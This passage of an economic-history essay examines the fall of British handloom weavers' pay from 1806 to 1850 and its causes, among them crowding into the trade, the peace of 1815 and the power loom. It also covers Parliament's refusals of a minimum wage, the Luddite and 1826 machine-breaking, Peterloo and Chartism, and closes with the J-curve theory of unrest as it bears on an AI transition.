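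Weavers whose work took unusual skill, or both skill and strength, avoided the worst of the fall in pay. Commissioners who investigated the trade from 1839 found them earning 20 to 28 shillings a week, while the worst-paid weavers, whose work needed neither, earned 5 or 6.

### The boom and the crowd it drew

Machine-spun yarn set off a very fast boom. Imports of raw cotton grew by nearly 320% between 1781 and 1791. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer who employed many weavers, recalled that the weavers put looms in every lumber-room, barn and cart-house, knocking windows through the blank walls, and then built cottages with loom-shops attached. High pay drew people from other work. William Cunningham reports in *The Industrial Revolution* that farmers could keep their laborers only by raising wages. Allen estimates that by the early nineteenth century one British man in ten was weaving cotton.

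Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce Wood's estimates of how many people wove by hand and how many in factories. The power-loom counts come mostly from government inquiries.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Factory weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | no figure |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 14,150 |
| 1829–1831 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 55,500 |
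| 1833 | 213,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 1850 | 40,000 | no figure | no figure |
| 1862 | 3,000 | no figure | no figure |

Early counts are rough, and Bythell warns against leaning on them. He thinks that 200,000 to 250,000 is a fair range for the peak.

### Why pay fell before the power loom spread

Counts of power looms do not support the view that they caused the early part of the fall in handloom weavers' wages. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, says that the power loom spread throughout Britain between 1800 and 1820 and that weavers' wages collapsed as a result. But in 1813 there were only 2,400 power looms, one for every 88 handloom weavers. A power loom ran for longer hours than a weaver worked at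 home, but even if each matched a good weaver's speed for 13 hours a day, six days a week, together they did the work of fewer than 4,000 weavers, or under 2% of the trade. The same calculation for 1820 gives about a tenth.

Most of the fall in pay had happened by 1820. Wood's series falls by 141 pence between 1806 and 1820 but by only 24 pence in the next ten years, when the number of power looms roughly quadrupled. Piece rates fell even earlier. In one series given to Parliament in 1808, the rate drops from £5 in September 1802 to £2 5s in March 1808. The rate for a type of fine cambric fell from 31s 6d in 1800 to an average of 22 shillings in 1810 and 12 shillings in 1820. The weavers in the committee's table lost three quarters of their pay, although Schulze-Gaevernitz says power looms could not yet make their cloth. Chapman concludes that competition from the power loom was not very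 serious anywhere before 1812, and in many places not until much later. Weavers in Oldham began to feel it in 1818 or 1820.

Growth in the number of weavers explains part of the early fall in pay. On Wood's figures, merchants paid handloom weavers about £184,000 a week in 1806. If they had divided the same sum among the 240,000 weavers of 1820, each would have received 184 pence a week. Each received 99, and the weekly total had dropped to about £99,000. The larger number of weavers, taken alone, therefore accounts for about 56 pence of the 141-pence fall in weekly pay.

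Crowding probably did more than this sum suggests, because weaving was a small part of the cost of cloth. After paying for the yarn, at most a third of the price remained for the weaver and the merchant together. Halving the weaver's pay would therefore have made the cloth at most about a sixth cheaper, which would not have sold much more of it. Merchants had little reason to expand output enough to employ all the extra weavers at the old rate, so pay could fall a long way before they all found work. As rates fell, weavers also worked longer to make up the money, and the extra cloth pushed rates down again. Gillon, who spoke for the weavers in the 1835 debate, described this.

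The change from war to peace explains some of the sharpest drops in pay. Near Colne, in Lancashire, a weaving family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, the last full year of the war, and just under 27 in 1816. Machines did not spread quickly enough to explain that fall. An official report of 1835 found that weavers' pay had fallen to between a half and a third of its 1815 level, with the largest cuts in 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829. The 1826 cut came during a general slump that hit cotton particularly hard, and which the Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* dates to 1825–27. Chapman does not think the war alone explains the collapse, because the weavers' distress deepened after it ended in 1815. The peace is a more likely cause, since the years Allen identifies as good for weavers closely match the war years, and a trade that had taken in many newcomers was badly placed for a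 slump.

The 1835 committee blamed machinery, taxes left over from the war, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, the export of British yarn, and competition among manufacturers working on low profits. Schulze-Gaevernitz puts most weight on the exports. British mills sold cheap yarn to Continental weavers, who could work for less because their food was cheaper, and British weavers had to match their price. The spinning machines that had made weavers scarce in Lancashire thus gave them competitors abroad. This explanation is plausible and fits the early date of the decline, but Schulze-Gaevernitz offers no measure of how much work moved.

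The power loom affected weavers' pay most after 1820, when it prevented a recovery. Raw cotton imports grew by 85% between 1821 and 1831, which might have raised pay again if people had still done nearly all the weaving by hand, but the factories expanded instead. Allen puts the loom's average speed at about 65 picks a minute in the first two decades of the century, 76 in 1822, 100 in 1836 and 200 in 1860. At the 1822 speed, one person minding two looms for factory hours could weave about four times as much as a good handloom weaver. Maxwell gave the Commons the same ratio in 1835. The historian David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, claims up to fifteen times as much for the mid-1820s, which is hard to reconcile with these speeds.

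The number of handloom weavers started to fall only in 1832. Cunningham records that an 1840 inquiry heard that machines had put few hand looms out of use because the cotton trade had grown so much. But by Wood's count, more than 100,000 weavers had left the trade or died since 1831. Hand weaving lasted longest where merchants needed only small quantities or where fashions changed quickly. In 1840 people still doubted that machines could ever do such work.

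### Why so few left

Handloom weaving gained 56,000 workers in the same fourteen years, even though its pay fell by more than half. Landes attributed this to men's refusal to give up their independence for better-paid factory work under stricter discipline. Weavers had set their own hours and worked among their families, and many thought of a factory hand as a kind of servant. The Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (1827) pointed instead to a labor market with too many workers for the work available.

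The labor market probably explains more, at least until the 1820s, because the factories had few jobs to offer. Employment in cotton factories, including spinning, grew by only 36,000 between 1806 and 1820. The first power-loom weavers were nearly all women, helped by children, and as late as 1824 the only men in a weaving factory were usually those who prepared the yarn. The pay was not very attractive either. Factory workers earned an average of 124 pence a week in 1820, 25% more than handloom weavers did but far less than weavers had earned in 1806.

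Other trades were no easier to enter. Maxwell told the Commons that farming already had more laborers than it could use, and that craft unions kept weavers out because they feared weavers would lower wages. Some weavers owed money to their masters and could not leave. Others could not spare the few days it took to learn a different kind of weaving, or the 20 shillings to refit a loom, which by the 1830s was nearly four weeks' pay for the worst-off. Still, whole villages did switch from cotton to linen. The emigration committee proposed helping weavers move abroad if they also farmed a little land, since they knew how to work the soil.

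Weavers' families may have adjusted by sending daughters to the mill while fathers stayed at the loom, since women and children filled most of the early factory jobs. If so, household income held up better than the weavers' own pay, and some of the income that Hickson suspected weavers of hiding may have come from the mill.

### How high pay helped to bring in the power loom

The power loom existed for years before it made money. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built one after a dinner conversation in 1784. He spent about £30,000 on his looms and never made a profit from them. William Horrocks of Stockport patented the first commercially successful design in 1803. It averaged 35 picks a minute, about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. Allen asks how such a slow machine could cover its costs.

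Factories had some advantages that did not depend on speed. An owner could run the looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and hire women, who earned less than handloom weavers. A second invention, the dressing machine, also dates from 1803. Weavers had to keep stopping the loom to stiffen the lengthwise threads with flour paste. The dressing machine stiffened the threads beforehand, so one weaver with an assistant could mind two looms.

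Allen's answer is that handloom weavers had become expensive. Their pay was part of the price of cloth, and power-loom factories sold cloth at the same price. When home weavers earned more, factory owners received more for each piece and could profit from worse looms.

To test this, Allen calculates the profits of a mill with 100 power looms, a steam engine and dressing machines, which cost about £4,500 to build. He assumes that the mill runs for ten years, sells its cloth at the average price of 1800–1814, and pays for yarn, coal, flour and labor. Investors at the time expected a return of 10 to 15%. The mill earns 10% a year if its looms run at 36 picks a minute and 15% at 38. It loses 11% a year at 30 picks, and at 25 its sales do not cover the cost of yarn and wages. Horrocks's loom went into use at 35 picks, just below the 36 needed for a 10% return.

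Allen then supposes that the weaving boom had never happened and weavers had kept earning a laborer's wage. Cloth would have sold for 249 pence a piece instead of 279, and looms would have needed to run at about 64 picks a minute to be profitable. A mill with 100 looms running at 36 picks, 12 hours a day and six days a week, would make nearly 9,000 pieces a year, so the weavers' high pay was worth about £1,100 a year to its owner, a quarter of what the mill had cost to build. By Allen's dating, looms did not reach 64 picks until 1822, after firms had spent almost twenty years running and improving slower ones. Without the boom, somebody would have had to pay for all that improvement before selling any cloth. Allen concludes that the power loom might never have been invented.

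The calculation supports the weaker conclusion that the loom would have come later and cost more to develop. The dressing machine also mattered as much as the weavers' pay. Without it, Horrocks's loom would not have covered its running costs even at the high prices of 1800–1814, and owners would have had to wait for looms as good as those of 1815. The model comes close to matching how quickly Horrocks's loom was adopted, but one close match is weak evidence that the model is right.

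By Allen's reasoning, hand weavers' falling pay also helps explain why the power loom spread so slowly at first. As their pay fell after 1806, so did the price of cloth, and a power loom had to be faster to earn the same return. By 1820 weavers earned less than laborers, so the threshold speed should have been higher than 64. The manufacturer John Kennedy wrote in 1819 that it was still doubtful whether the labor saved by power looms paid for the engine and the machines.

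Allen also draws evidence from the linen industry in Ulster, in the north of Ireland. Weavers there still used hand looms in the 1840s, by which time power looms had driven most cotton handloom weavers in Britain out of business. Cotton power looms could weave linen with small changes, and Ulster had close ties to Britain, but labor was much cheaper there. An Irish writer recalled in 1862 that as long as a man would work a hand loom for a shilling a day, nobody thought a power loom could do the work much more cheaply. The famine of the 1840s killed or drove away much of the population. Wages rose in the 1850s, and linen manufacturers began to install power looms.

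The comparison is good evidence that low wages delay the use of a machine, but it does not show that high wages cause inventions. Low wages also did not always delay machines. In 1830 British cotton weavers earned 75 pence a week, about a shilling a day too, yet the number of power looms in Britain nearly doubled in the next few years. Something besides weavers' wages must explain the difference between Lancashire and Ulster. Linen yarn stretches less than cotton and needed sturdier looms, and Lancashire already had the mills, engines and mechanics.

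Published criticism of Allen is mostly about spinning. His wider theory is that Britain industrialized first because its labor was expensive, which made machines worth inventing. *Response to Allen*, by the economic historians Jane Humphries and Schneider, defends their research on hand spinners' wages against this theory and disputes that rising pay made spinning machines profitable. *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* (2016), by Pseudoerasmus, an economic history blogger who admires Allen's work, doubts the theory as a whole. A note from Equitable Growth, a research organization, replies that an earlier critique by Humphries strengthens the theory. Allen's reply to Humphries and Schneider cites the power loom as further support. Even if Humphries and Schneider are right about spinners, the power-loom argument could survive, since it rests on weavers'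 pay, for which there is separate evidence.

In Allen's account, wages influence which tasks machines take over, an effect that Korinek and Suh's model leaves out. In Lancashire, the high cost of one kind of labor gave inventors a reason to mechanize it. If this holds generally, a shortage of workers in the last human tasks would raise their pay but also shorten the time they could earn it.

### Wages in the rest of the economy

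How badly off the weavers were depends partly on how other workers were doing, which economic historians have debated for decades. They largely agree on money wages but disagree about prices. Feinstein calculates that average real wages in Britain rose by 21% between 1815 and 1851. Allen, using Feinstein's wages with a revised price index, gets 25%, and Clark gets 51%.

Much of the argument has been about how much of their income workers spent on bread. Feinstein put bread and flour at about 30% of a working family's spending. Clark at first put them at 18.5%, partly on the strength of a 1734 pamphlet that gave 12.5%. Allen objected that the pamphlet's author was making a political case, and checked both estimates against the supply of wheat. Feinstein's share implied that people ate more wheat than the country had, and Clark's implied that they ate far less. Allen settled on 28.5%. Clark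 has since raised his share for bread to around 30% but kept several food prices that Allen rejects. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen.

Weavers' real pay fell heavily whichever of these price series is used, but the choice of series changes the estimate of what other workers were gaining. On Clark's figures, average real wages began to rise during the 1810s, so other workers' pay was rising while weavers' pay fell. On Feinstein's and Allen's figures, real wages were flat until the middle or late 1820s, so a weaver who gave up the loom in 1815 would have joined a workforce that was not gaining either. Coal mining was growing quickly, but a miner in Northumberland earned slightly less a day in 1822 than at the start of the century. Cotton factory workers' real pay fell by about 10% between 1806 and 1820.

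All three series show real wages growing steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Handloom weavers left the trade fastest in the same years, and their number fell by more than 100,000 between 1831 and 1839 and by another 95,000 by 1850. By then most of them had spent twenty years or more on falling pay.

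## The weavers' petitions and protests, and how the state answered

For about forty years, handloom weavers asked Parliament to protect their pay. Parliament debated their petitions, heard their evidence and published long reports on their trade, but it never set a minimum rate. The weavers also went on strike, broke machines and campaigned for the vote, and governments responded with soldiers, trials and, from the 1830s, new permanent officials.

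### When machines seemed harmless

Lancashire crowds had attacked machines before the weaving boom. In 1768 they drove James Hargreaves, inventor of the spinning jenny, out of the Blackburn district, as Schofield (1998) recounts in *Social Unrest*, and in 1779 rioters wrecked spinning machinery in several parts of the county. After that, attacks on spinning machines stopped. The Hammonds, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, argued that this was because weaving soon gave work to anybody a spinning machine displaced. Many economists of the day came to expect that every new machine would do as little harm, but they overlooked the women in farming parishes who had lost their spinning work.

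Ricardo shared this expectation for years. When the writer John Barton argued in 1817 that machinery could reduce the demand for labor, Ricardo replied in a letter that no new machine entirely replaces human work. He repeated the general claim in the House of Commons on 16 December 1819, saying that if machines produced too much cotton cloth, manufacturers would move their time and capital to something else (Hansard, *HC Deb 16 December 1819*). The same day, a member presented a petition about Peterloo, the meeting in Manchester that summer where cavalry had ridden into a crowd of reformers (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*).

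By the spring of 1821 Ricardo had changed his mind, and the chapter he added to *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* rests on a worked example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to workers as wages. The workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist sets half of them to building a machine. At the end of that year he owns a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. He takes his usual profit out of the necessities, so he has £5,500 for next year's wages instead of £13,000. He is as rich as before, but at the old wage he can employ only 42% as many people.

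Ricardo explained that he had wrongly assumed that whatever raised owners' income also raised the total output from which workers live. In his example, the owner's profit stays at £2,000 while total output falls by half. He concluded that workers who thought machinery often harmed them were right, by the principles of economics. But his example was of a sudden invention paid for with money that used to pay wages. He thought real inventions came gradually and were mostly paid for with new savings, so the demand for labor would keep growing, though more slowly than capital. He opposed any attempt to discourage machines because he thought owners would take their capital abroad.

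Historians disagree about why Ricardo changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson, who credit the collapse in the weavers' pay, point out that he had already rejected Barton's argument once. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819, sat on a committee on poor relief, and heard repeatedly of the weavers' anger. Liberty Fund's *Editor's Intro to Principles of Political Economy*, by the economist Piero Sraffa, uses Ricardo's papers to trace a slower change through argument. In the autumn of 1820, in one of his notes on a book by Thomas Malthus, Ricardo asked what would happen to workers if horses could do almost all their work. His friend Mallet recorded in his diary that Ricardo traced the chapter to an objection Mallet had raised over dinner. Both explanations could be true, but the papers are the stronger evidence because they show Ricardo working on the problem, while the link to the weavers is inferred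 from what he must have heard.

Ricardo's followers were dismayed. The Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch had dropped his doubts about machinery at Ricardo's urging, and had defended machines in print a month before he learned that Ricardo had changed sides. McCulloch complained of the "extreme erroneousness" of Ricardo's new principles. Malthus, Robert Torrens and Nassau Senior also opposed them, according to *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2019). Senior later had a large part in deciding what Parliament heard about the weavers.

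The new theory made little difference to Ricardo's politics. In May 1823 hand weavers from Stockport petitioned for a minimum wage and complained that improved machines were taking their work. Attwood, the member who presented the petition, did not support a minimum, but he thought that people who asked to be compensated for a living lost to machines had raised "a question of great extent and difficulty." Nobody took up that question. In his reply, recorded in Hansard (*HC Deb 30 May 1823*), Ricardo agreed that machinery could harm the working classes generally, but said he would not tolerate any law against it, because foreign competitors would go on using it. He recommended forethought and prudence to the workers, by which he presumably meant smaller families.

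### The minimum wage that Parliament refused

The Stockport weavers were repeating a request that was already at least fifteen years old. An 1800 law let weavers and their employers take pay disputes to arbitration, but it worked badly, and an 1804 amendment did no better. Weavers then asked for a legal minimum rate. On 19 May 1808 a minister, George Rose, asked the Commons for leave to introduce a bill to set one. He said he did not believe in a minimum wage himself and was acting because the weavers wanted it and their employers consented. The minimum would have applied to the piece rate, and only in places that had petitioned.

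Hansard's *HC Deb 19 May 1808* records almost no support for a legal minimum wage. Davies Giddy argued that the weavers were suffering because excessive pay had once drawn too many people into the trade, and that a minimum would draw in more. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer and the father of the later prime minister, blamed the closing of foreign markets and predicted mass dismissals. Spencer Perceval, the chancellor of the exchequer, expected employers to keep only the best workers. He thought it kinder to disappoint the weavers after a debate than without one, and Rose withdrew the motion the same day.

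Giddy's diagnosis was good, since crowding explains much of the early fall in pay, but the predictions of ruin were weaker. Weaving was such a small part of the cost of cloth that paying weavers a fifth more would have raised its price by at most about 7%, and in 1808 there were too few power looms to take the business away. A minimum wage would still have left more weavers than work without limits on entry to the trade, which nobody in the debate proposed. Some merchants had reason to want a minimum wage because it would have stopped rivals from undercutting them. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes a witness in 1808 who said that most of the smaller manufacturers in his town had petitioned for it, although Peel told the Commons that such support was very limited. By the 1830s the case against a minimum wage was much stronger, because power-loom factories could have taken whatever work it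 priced out. The minimum wage probably had its best chance when Parliament first refused it, though this is conjecture.

Thousands of weavers went on strike within days. Strikers took shuttles from people who kept working, which made their looms useless, and dripped acid through broken windows onto unfinished cloth. A crowd freed some arrested strikers and burned down the jail. HISCOD, a database of historical social conflicts, also records soldiers pouring into Manchester from all around, but describes the strike as a whole as involving little violence. At Royton, near Oldham, weavers and other townspeople met after the refusal and issued a joint statement of their sufferings, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest*.

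The weavers petitioned again in February 1809. Hansard's *HC Deb 24 February 1809* shows that Giddy opposed them at once, calling the legal fixing of any price or wage "the most ruinous principle." A select committee rejected further petitions in 1811. Old statutes in England and Scotland still allowed magistrates to set wages, and in 1812 weavers around Glasgow went to court and won a table of rates. Their employers refused to pay it, the weavers struck, and the authorities jailed the strike's leaders. Parliament repealed the statutes in 1813.

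### Unions and machine-breakers

Strikers risked prison because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise their pay. Two magistrates could jail an offender for up to three months without a jury. Enforcement was uneven. In 1818 Manchester's magistrates declined to treat a crowd standing quietly outside a mill as intimidation, which exasperated mill owners. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824, and a law of 1825 allowed workers to bargain together over pay and hours but punished intimidation. These changes came too late to help the weavers much. They were scattered over hundreds of villages, worked for competing merchants at different local rates, and could not keep newcomers out.

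The protest people now remember best is the machine-breaking of 1811–1813 by the Luddites, who took their name from an imaginary leader called Ned Ludd. Only some of them were handloom weavers. The movement began in Nottinghamshire among framework knitters, who made stockings on hand-operated frames. They broke the frames of employers who cut rates or made shoddy goods, a tactic the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot." For the most part they were not fighting a new invention. In Yorkshire the Luddites were croppers, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth and wanted to stop the machines that did the same work. In Lancashire and Cheshire, weavers and people from other trades attacked power looms, and the attacks overlapped with riots over food prices.

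The attacks in Lancashire and Cheshire took place within a few weeks in 1812. On 14 April rioters at Stockport destroyed a manufacturer's steam-powered looms and set his house on fire. Six days later several thousand people attacked a factory at Middleton. According to the early account in History of Information's *The Ludd Machine-Breaking Riots Occur*, soldiers defending the factory killed four of them. The next day a crowd burned down the house of one of the owners. Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the major waves of machine-breaking coincided with economic crises in 1811, 1816, 1826 and 1830, which suggests that hardship did more than new machines to set them off.

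The government responded mainly with force. In 1812 Parliament made breaking stocking and lace frames punishable by death. The army sent about 12,000 troops into the disturbed counties. Special courts hanged eight people at Lancaster, some of them for food riots, and seventeen at York. At the end of 1813 Parliament replaced the death penalty for frame-breaking with transportation to a penal colony for seven years to life. Luddite Bicentenary (2013) reprints the act.

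### How demands about pay became demands for the vote

The end of the war in 1815 brought deep cuts in piece rates, and a new Corn Law kept out cheap foreign grain. In March 1817 several thousand men, many of them weavers, set out from Manchester for London to petition the Prince Regent, carrying blankets for the journey. Troops broke up the march. The government had already suspended habeas corpus, the rule against imprisonment without trial, and did not restore it until early 1818.

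In the summer of 1818 about a dozen trades around Manchester went on strike. Hall's *Tyranny, Work and Politics* covers the weavers' part in detail. Trade was improving, but weavers' pay rates were not. On 27 July weavers' delegates from across the cotton district met at Bury and demanded an advance of seven shillings in the pound, or 35%. In their address they cited Adam Smith, who had written that a worker should earn enough to keep a family, and said that most weavers earned six shillings a week. Employers in Ashton, Leigh and Oldham agreed to pay the advance if the other districts did. Those in Bolton offered less. From 1 September thousands of weavers marched through Manchester behind banners reading "seven shillings or nothing."

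After several hours of argument on 5 September, the delegates voted to take the advance in two installments, four shillings immediately and three in October. Most weavers went back to work. On 16 September the authorities issued warrants for the strike's leaders on charges of conspiracy. One of them, Ellison, had chaired the meeting, argued for the compromise and urged the weavers to keep out of politics.

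Experiences like Ellison's gave reformers their best argument. Reformers told the weavers that Parliament had refused a minimum wage, banned unions and made bread expensive because workers had no say in electing it. William Cobbett, the most widely read radical journalist of the day, asked the Manchester spinners whether the Combination Act would ever have passed if journeymen had had the vote. The weaver and poet Samuel Bamford recalled that Cobbett's readers learned to blame misgovernment for their suffering, and that riots then became rare. Weavers in different villages were paid different rates by different merchants, but they could all demand the vote together.

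The shift was partial and took persuasion. Weavers quarreled over politics all through the 1818 strike. At Oldham and Stockport, part of the crowd wanted to hear the reformers and part wanted to talk only about wages. The reformers made their case through a radical newspaper, the *Manchester Observer*, and at least sixteen open-air meetings between March and September. Weavers made up 11 of the 33 speakers and chairmen at these meetings whose occupations are known. This is good evidence that weavers took part, but not that they were keener reformers than their neighbors, since weavers were also a large share of the region's population. In east Lancashire, somewhat further north, about 40% of the population were handloom weavers in the mid-1820s, according to the Open University.

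The campaign reached its height on 16 August 1819, when perhaps 60,000 people gathered in St Peter's Field in Manchester to hear the reformer Henry Hunt. The magistrates ordered his arrest. Part-time cavalry drawn from local men of property rode into the crowd, followed by regular cavalry, and at least fifteen people died. The event became known as Peterloo, a bitter play on Waterloo. Acemoglu and Johnson see an evident link to the weavers' discontent, which had peaked in the previous two years. The government backed the magistrates and in December passed the Six Acts, which limited public meetings, banned military drilling and made radical papers more expensive and riskier to publish. One opponent protested that the bill against seditious libel would "cramp every thing like free discussion upon political subjects" (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*, 24 December 1819).

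Historians disagree about how closely the weavers' economic and political demands were linked. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class*, treats them as one movement and calls Lancashire radicalism between 1816 and 1820 a movement of weavers. Bythell and several others separate wage disputes from politics and see the 1818 strikes as mainly about money. Hall largely sides with Thompson because known reformers led weavers' committees in Ashton and Oldham. The Hammonds, who shared Thompson's sympathy for the weavers, doubted that the Luddites seriously planned a revolution and blamed government spies for much of the talk of one. Thompson thought some of the plotting was real.

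Much of the evidence comes from magistrates' letters and the reports of paid informers, who had reasons to make a conspiracy sound larger than it was. Hall's case is better supported than Thompson's claims about secret plots, because speeches and committee elections happened in public and newspapers reported many of them. But Hall also describes many weavers who wanted only the seven shillings.

### The rising of 1826

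Reform agitation died down after 1820, when trade improved and the Six Acts were in force. The slump of 1825–27 then hit weavers whose pay was already very low. Turner reports in *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver* that 76 people entered the Blackburn workhouse in one week of April 1826, bringing the number inside to 678. The weavers turned to machine-breaking, contrary to what Bamford's recollection might suggest.

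On 24 April more than 1,000 people met near Accrington and split into groups. By evening they had destroyed 415 power looms in seven mills, and they broke another 158 the next day. On the third day, at Chatterton, about 3,000 people faced twenty riflemen, who fired more than 600 bullets. Scott and Hurst, in *Giving dignity to the dead*, traced the victims through newspapers and parish registers. The inquest named six dead, but the true number may be nine or more. Only two of the six were handloom weavers. The others included a blacksmith, a cotton mill worker and a woman waiting for a coach.

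The rioters seem to have spared nearly everything except power looms. Open University's *The Weavers Uprising and Chatterton Massacre* counts more than 1,100 looms destroyed at 38 mills, including those destroyed elsewhere in the following days. That is about 2% of the power looms Britain had by 1830, so the damage did not slow their spread.

Judges at Lancaster tried 65 people that August and sentenced 41 of them to death. Lancaster Castle's *The Lancashire Riots* records that all 41 were reprieved and that ten were sentenced to transportation for life instead. Scott and Hurst found that at least two leaders sentenced to transportation died on a prison ship before they could sail. One was James Chambers, a farmer of about 55, who had reportedly asked the soldiers, "What, are we all to be clamed [dialect for starved]?"

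Ministers refused to support the weavers' incomes, arguing that relief would encourage employers to pay even less. The Open University account calls this a very weak argument. It had some basis, though, since weavers themselves had accused manufacturers of using parish relief to subsidize low rates in the previous slump. Robert Peel, the home secretary and son of the manufacturer, went further and demanded that the protesters receive none of the charity Londoners were raising for the district, according to Manchester Histories' *Remembering the 1826 Weavers Uprising in East Lancashire*.

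### Inquiries, wage bills and the Charter

In 1834 the Commons appointed a select committee on the weavers' petitions, which heard evidence over two sessions and sided with the weavers. John Maxwell, its leading member, and John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer who sat for Oldham, wanted a law setting a minimum piece rate based on what employers had recently been paying. They hoped to stop the lowest-paying employers from pulling down everyone's wages, without raising wages far above the market. Maxwell's bill failed in 1835, as did further attempts over the next two years. Many members of the Commons owed their seats to borough voters enfranchised in 1832, few of whom were weavers.

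In 1837 the government appointed a royal commission instead. Its assistant commissioners toured the weaving districts and collected a great deal of information on pay, hours and food. Nassau Senior, who had opposed Ricardo's view of machinery, wrote much of the final report of 1841. The commissioners concluded that no law could raise weavers' wages while there were too many weavers, and advised them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it. By then the advice was sound, but it came more than thirty years after Giddy described the same problem to the Commons.

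Many weavers had already turned to Chartism, the largest of the campaigns for the vote. The People's Charter of 1838 demanded the vote for all men, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, pay for members of Parliament, an end to their property qualification, and annual elections. Lancashire reformers had made the first and last of these demands in 1818. Handloom weavers were among the movement's strongest supporters in Lancashire and the West Riding of Yorkshire, and those who had failed to get wage bills passed had reason to join. A petition with about 1.3 million signatures reached the Commons in 1839, and members voted by 235 to 46 not to consider it. They rejected another in 1842, with about 3.3 million signatures, by 287 to 49.

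Many Chartists were not weavers, so the movement's size is a poor measure of the weavers' anger. Miners and ironworkers led the armed rising at Newport in Wales in 1839, where soldiers killed more than twenty people. Factory workers and miners were prominent in the great strikes of 1842, when marchers removed the plugs from mill boilers to stop the engines. By the last mass petition, in 1848, few handloom weavers were left in the cotton trade.

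### What the state gained, and why it survived

British governments ended these decades with far more power to inspect, administer and police the country than they had in 1808. Parliament passed laws on children's work in cotton mills in 1802 and 1819 but left enforcement to local magistrates, and the laws achieved little. The Factory Act of 1833 created four inspectors with the right to enter textile mills. It banned most work there by children under nine and limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week. Four men could visit only a fraction of the mills, but they reported directly to the government.

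According to Hall, when cotton spinners campaigned in 1818 for shorter hours for children, mill owners paid doctors to examine working conditions, and several of the doctors then gave Parliament evidence in favor of the fifteen-hour day. Employers dismissed and blacklisted several spinners who challenged the findings. Parliament had no inspectors who could go into the mills and check the doctors' evidence.

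The New Poor Law of 1834 put three commissioners in London in charge of poor relief, which each parish had run until then. They tried to end relief for healthy adults outside the workhouse, which threatened weavers who depended on the parish to top up their pay. Crowds and local officials in Lancashire and Yorkshire resisted until the commissioners let many northern districts go on much as before. London gained a professional police force in 1829, towns with elected councils had to set one up from 1835, and counties could do so from 1839. In 1839 the government also took temporary control of the police in Manchester, Bolton and Birmingham. A magistrate facing a crowd in 1819 had only soldiers and constables, most of them part-time. By the 1840s he might also have professional police. Parliament brought back the income tax in 1842, 26 years after abolishing it.

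Fear of disorder helped to produce the police, but the weavers' protests did not cause most of the other new institutions. The factory inspectors came out of a campaign by spinners, clergymen and reformers, and they regulated the factories that were replacing the weavers. The rising cost of poor relief and riots among farm laborers in the south were major reasons for creating the poor law commissioners. None of the new institutions raised weavers' pay. These changes are evidence that a government can build capacity during widespread anger, but weaker evidence that the anger causes it to do so.

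The state survived partly because its soldiers obeyed orders and because it combined harsh sentences with many reprieves. It also helped that the weavers, though numerous, lived mostly in a few districts and could not halt other trades by stopping work. Spinners and handloom weavers cooperated in 1818, but their interests differed, and by the 1830s some weaving families probably depended on mill wages. The Reform Act of 1832 also gave shopkeepers and manufacturers a reason to defend Parliament, and a revolution would probably have needed their support.

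The weavers mostly wanted Parliament to act, and few wanted to destroy it. They went on petitioning after every refusal, quoted old laws and respectable economists, and asked for the vote so that Parliament would listen to them. In this sense the state kept much of its legitimacy even among people it treated badly, although by 1818 some reformers were calling for arms and a march on London.

Economic growth may have mattered more than any of this. Most other workers' real wages were rising by the late 1830s. Parliament also made some concessions, repealing the Corn Laws in 1846 and limiting women and young people in textile factories to ten hours a day in 1847. Nobody knows how the state would have fared if most other workers' real wages had been falling along with the weavers'.

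## Whether a rise followed by a fall causes more unrest than steady hardship

The handloom weavers had prospered before their pay collapsed, which may have made them angrier than people who had always been poor. If so, rising wages early in an AI transition would make a later fall more dangerous. James Davies's J-curve theory of revolution supports this idea. Its critics reply that disappointment is far more common than revolt, and that people revolt when they can organize and have some hope of succeeding.

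### The J-curve and its critics

According to the J-curve theory, which the American political scientist James Davies put forward in 1962, revolution is most likely when a long period of rising expectations and rising satisfaction ends in a short, sharp reversal. People go on expecting improvement while their condition worsens, and the gap soon becomes intolerable. *The J-Curve Theory and the Black Urban Riots* (1977) credits Davies with joining two partial explanations. Karl Marx had expected workers to revolt as they grew poorer, and Alexis de Tocqueville had noticed that the French Revolution came after decades of improvement.

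Suppose a worker's pay rises by 3% a year for twenty years, from 100 to 181, and then drops to 120 within two years. The worker expected to earn about 192 by then, so the gap between expected and actual pay is 72, even though the pay is still 20% higher than at the start. A neighbor who earned 100 throughout has no gap. The theory predicts that the first worker is more likely to rebel, despite being better paid.

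Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) generalized the idea. Gurr defined relative deprivation as the difference between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get and keep. This difference can grow when expectations rise while living conditions stay the same, when conditions worsen while expectations stay the same, or when both rise together and then conditions stall or fall. Gurr called the third case progressive deprivation, and it is the same as Davies's J-curve. Gurr thought that whether the resulting anger became violence also depended on how strong the government and its opponents were.

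Some evidence across countries fits the J-curve. The Dupuy Institute's *Why Men Rebel?* (2016), a post by a group that studies armed conflict, describes data from about 1948 to 1968 in which rich countries were very stable and very poor ones less so. The least stable were those in between that were growing richer, which tended to be stable while they grew and unstable once growth stopped. But such countries also tend to have new governments and weak courts, which could cause unrest even without disappointed expectations.

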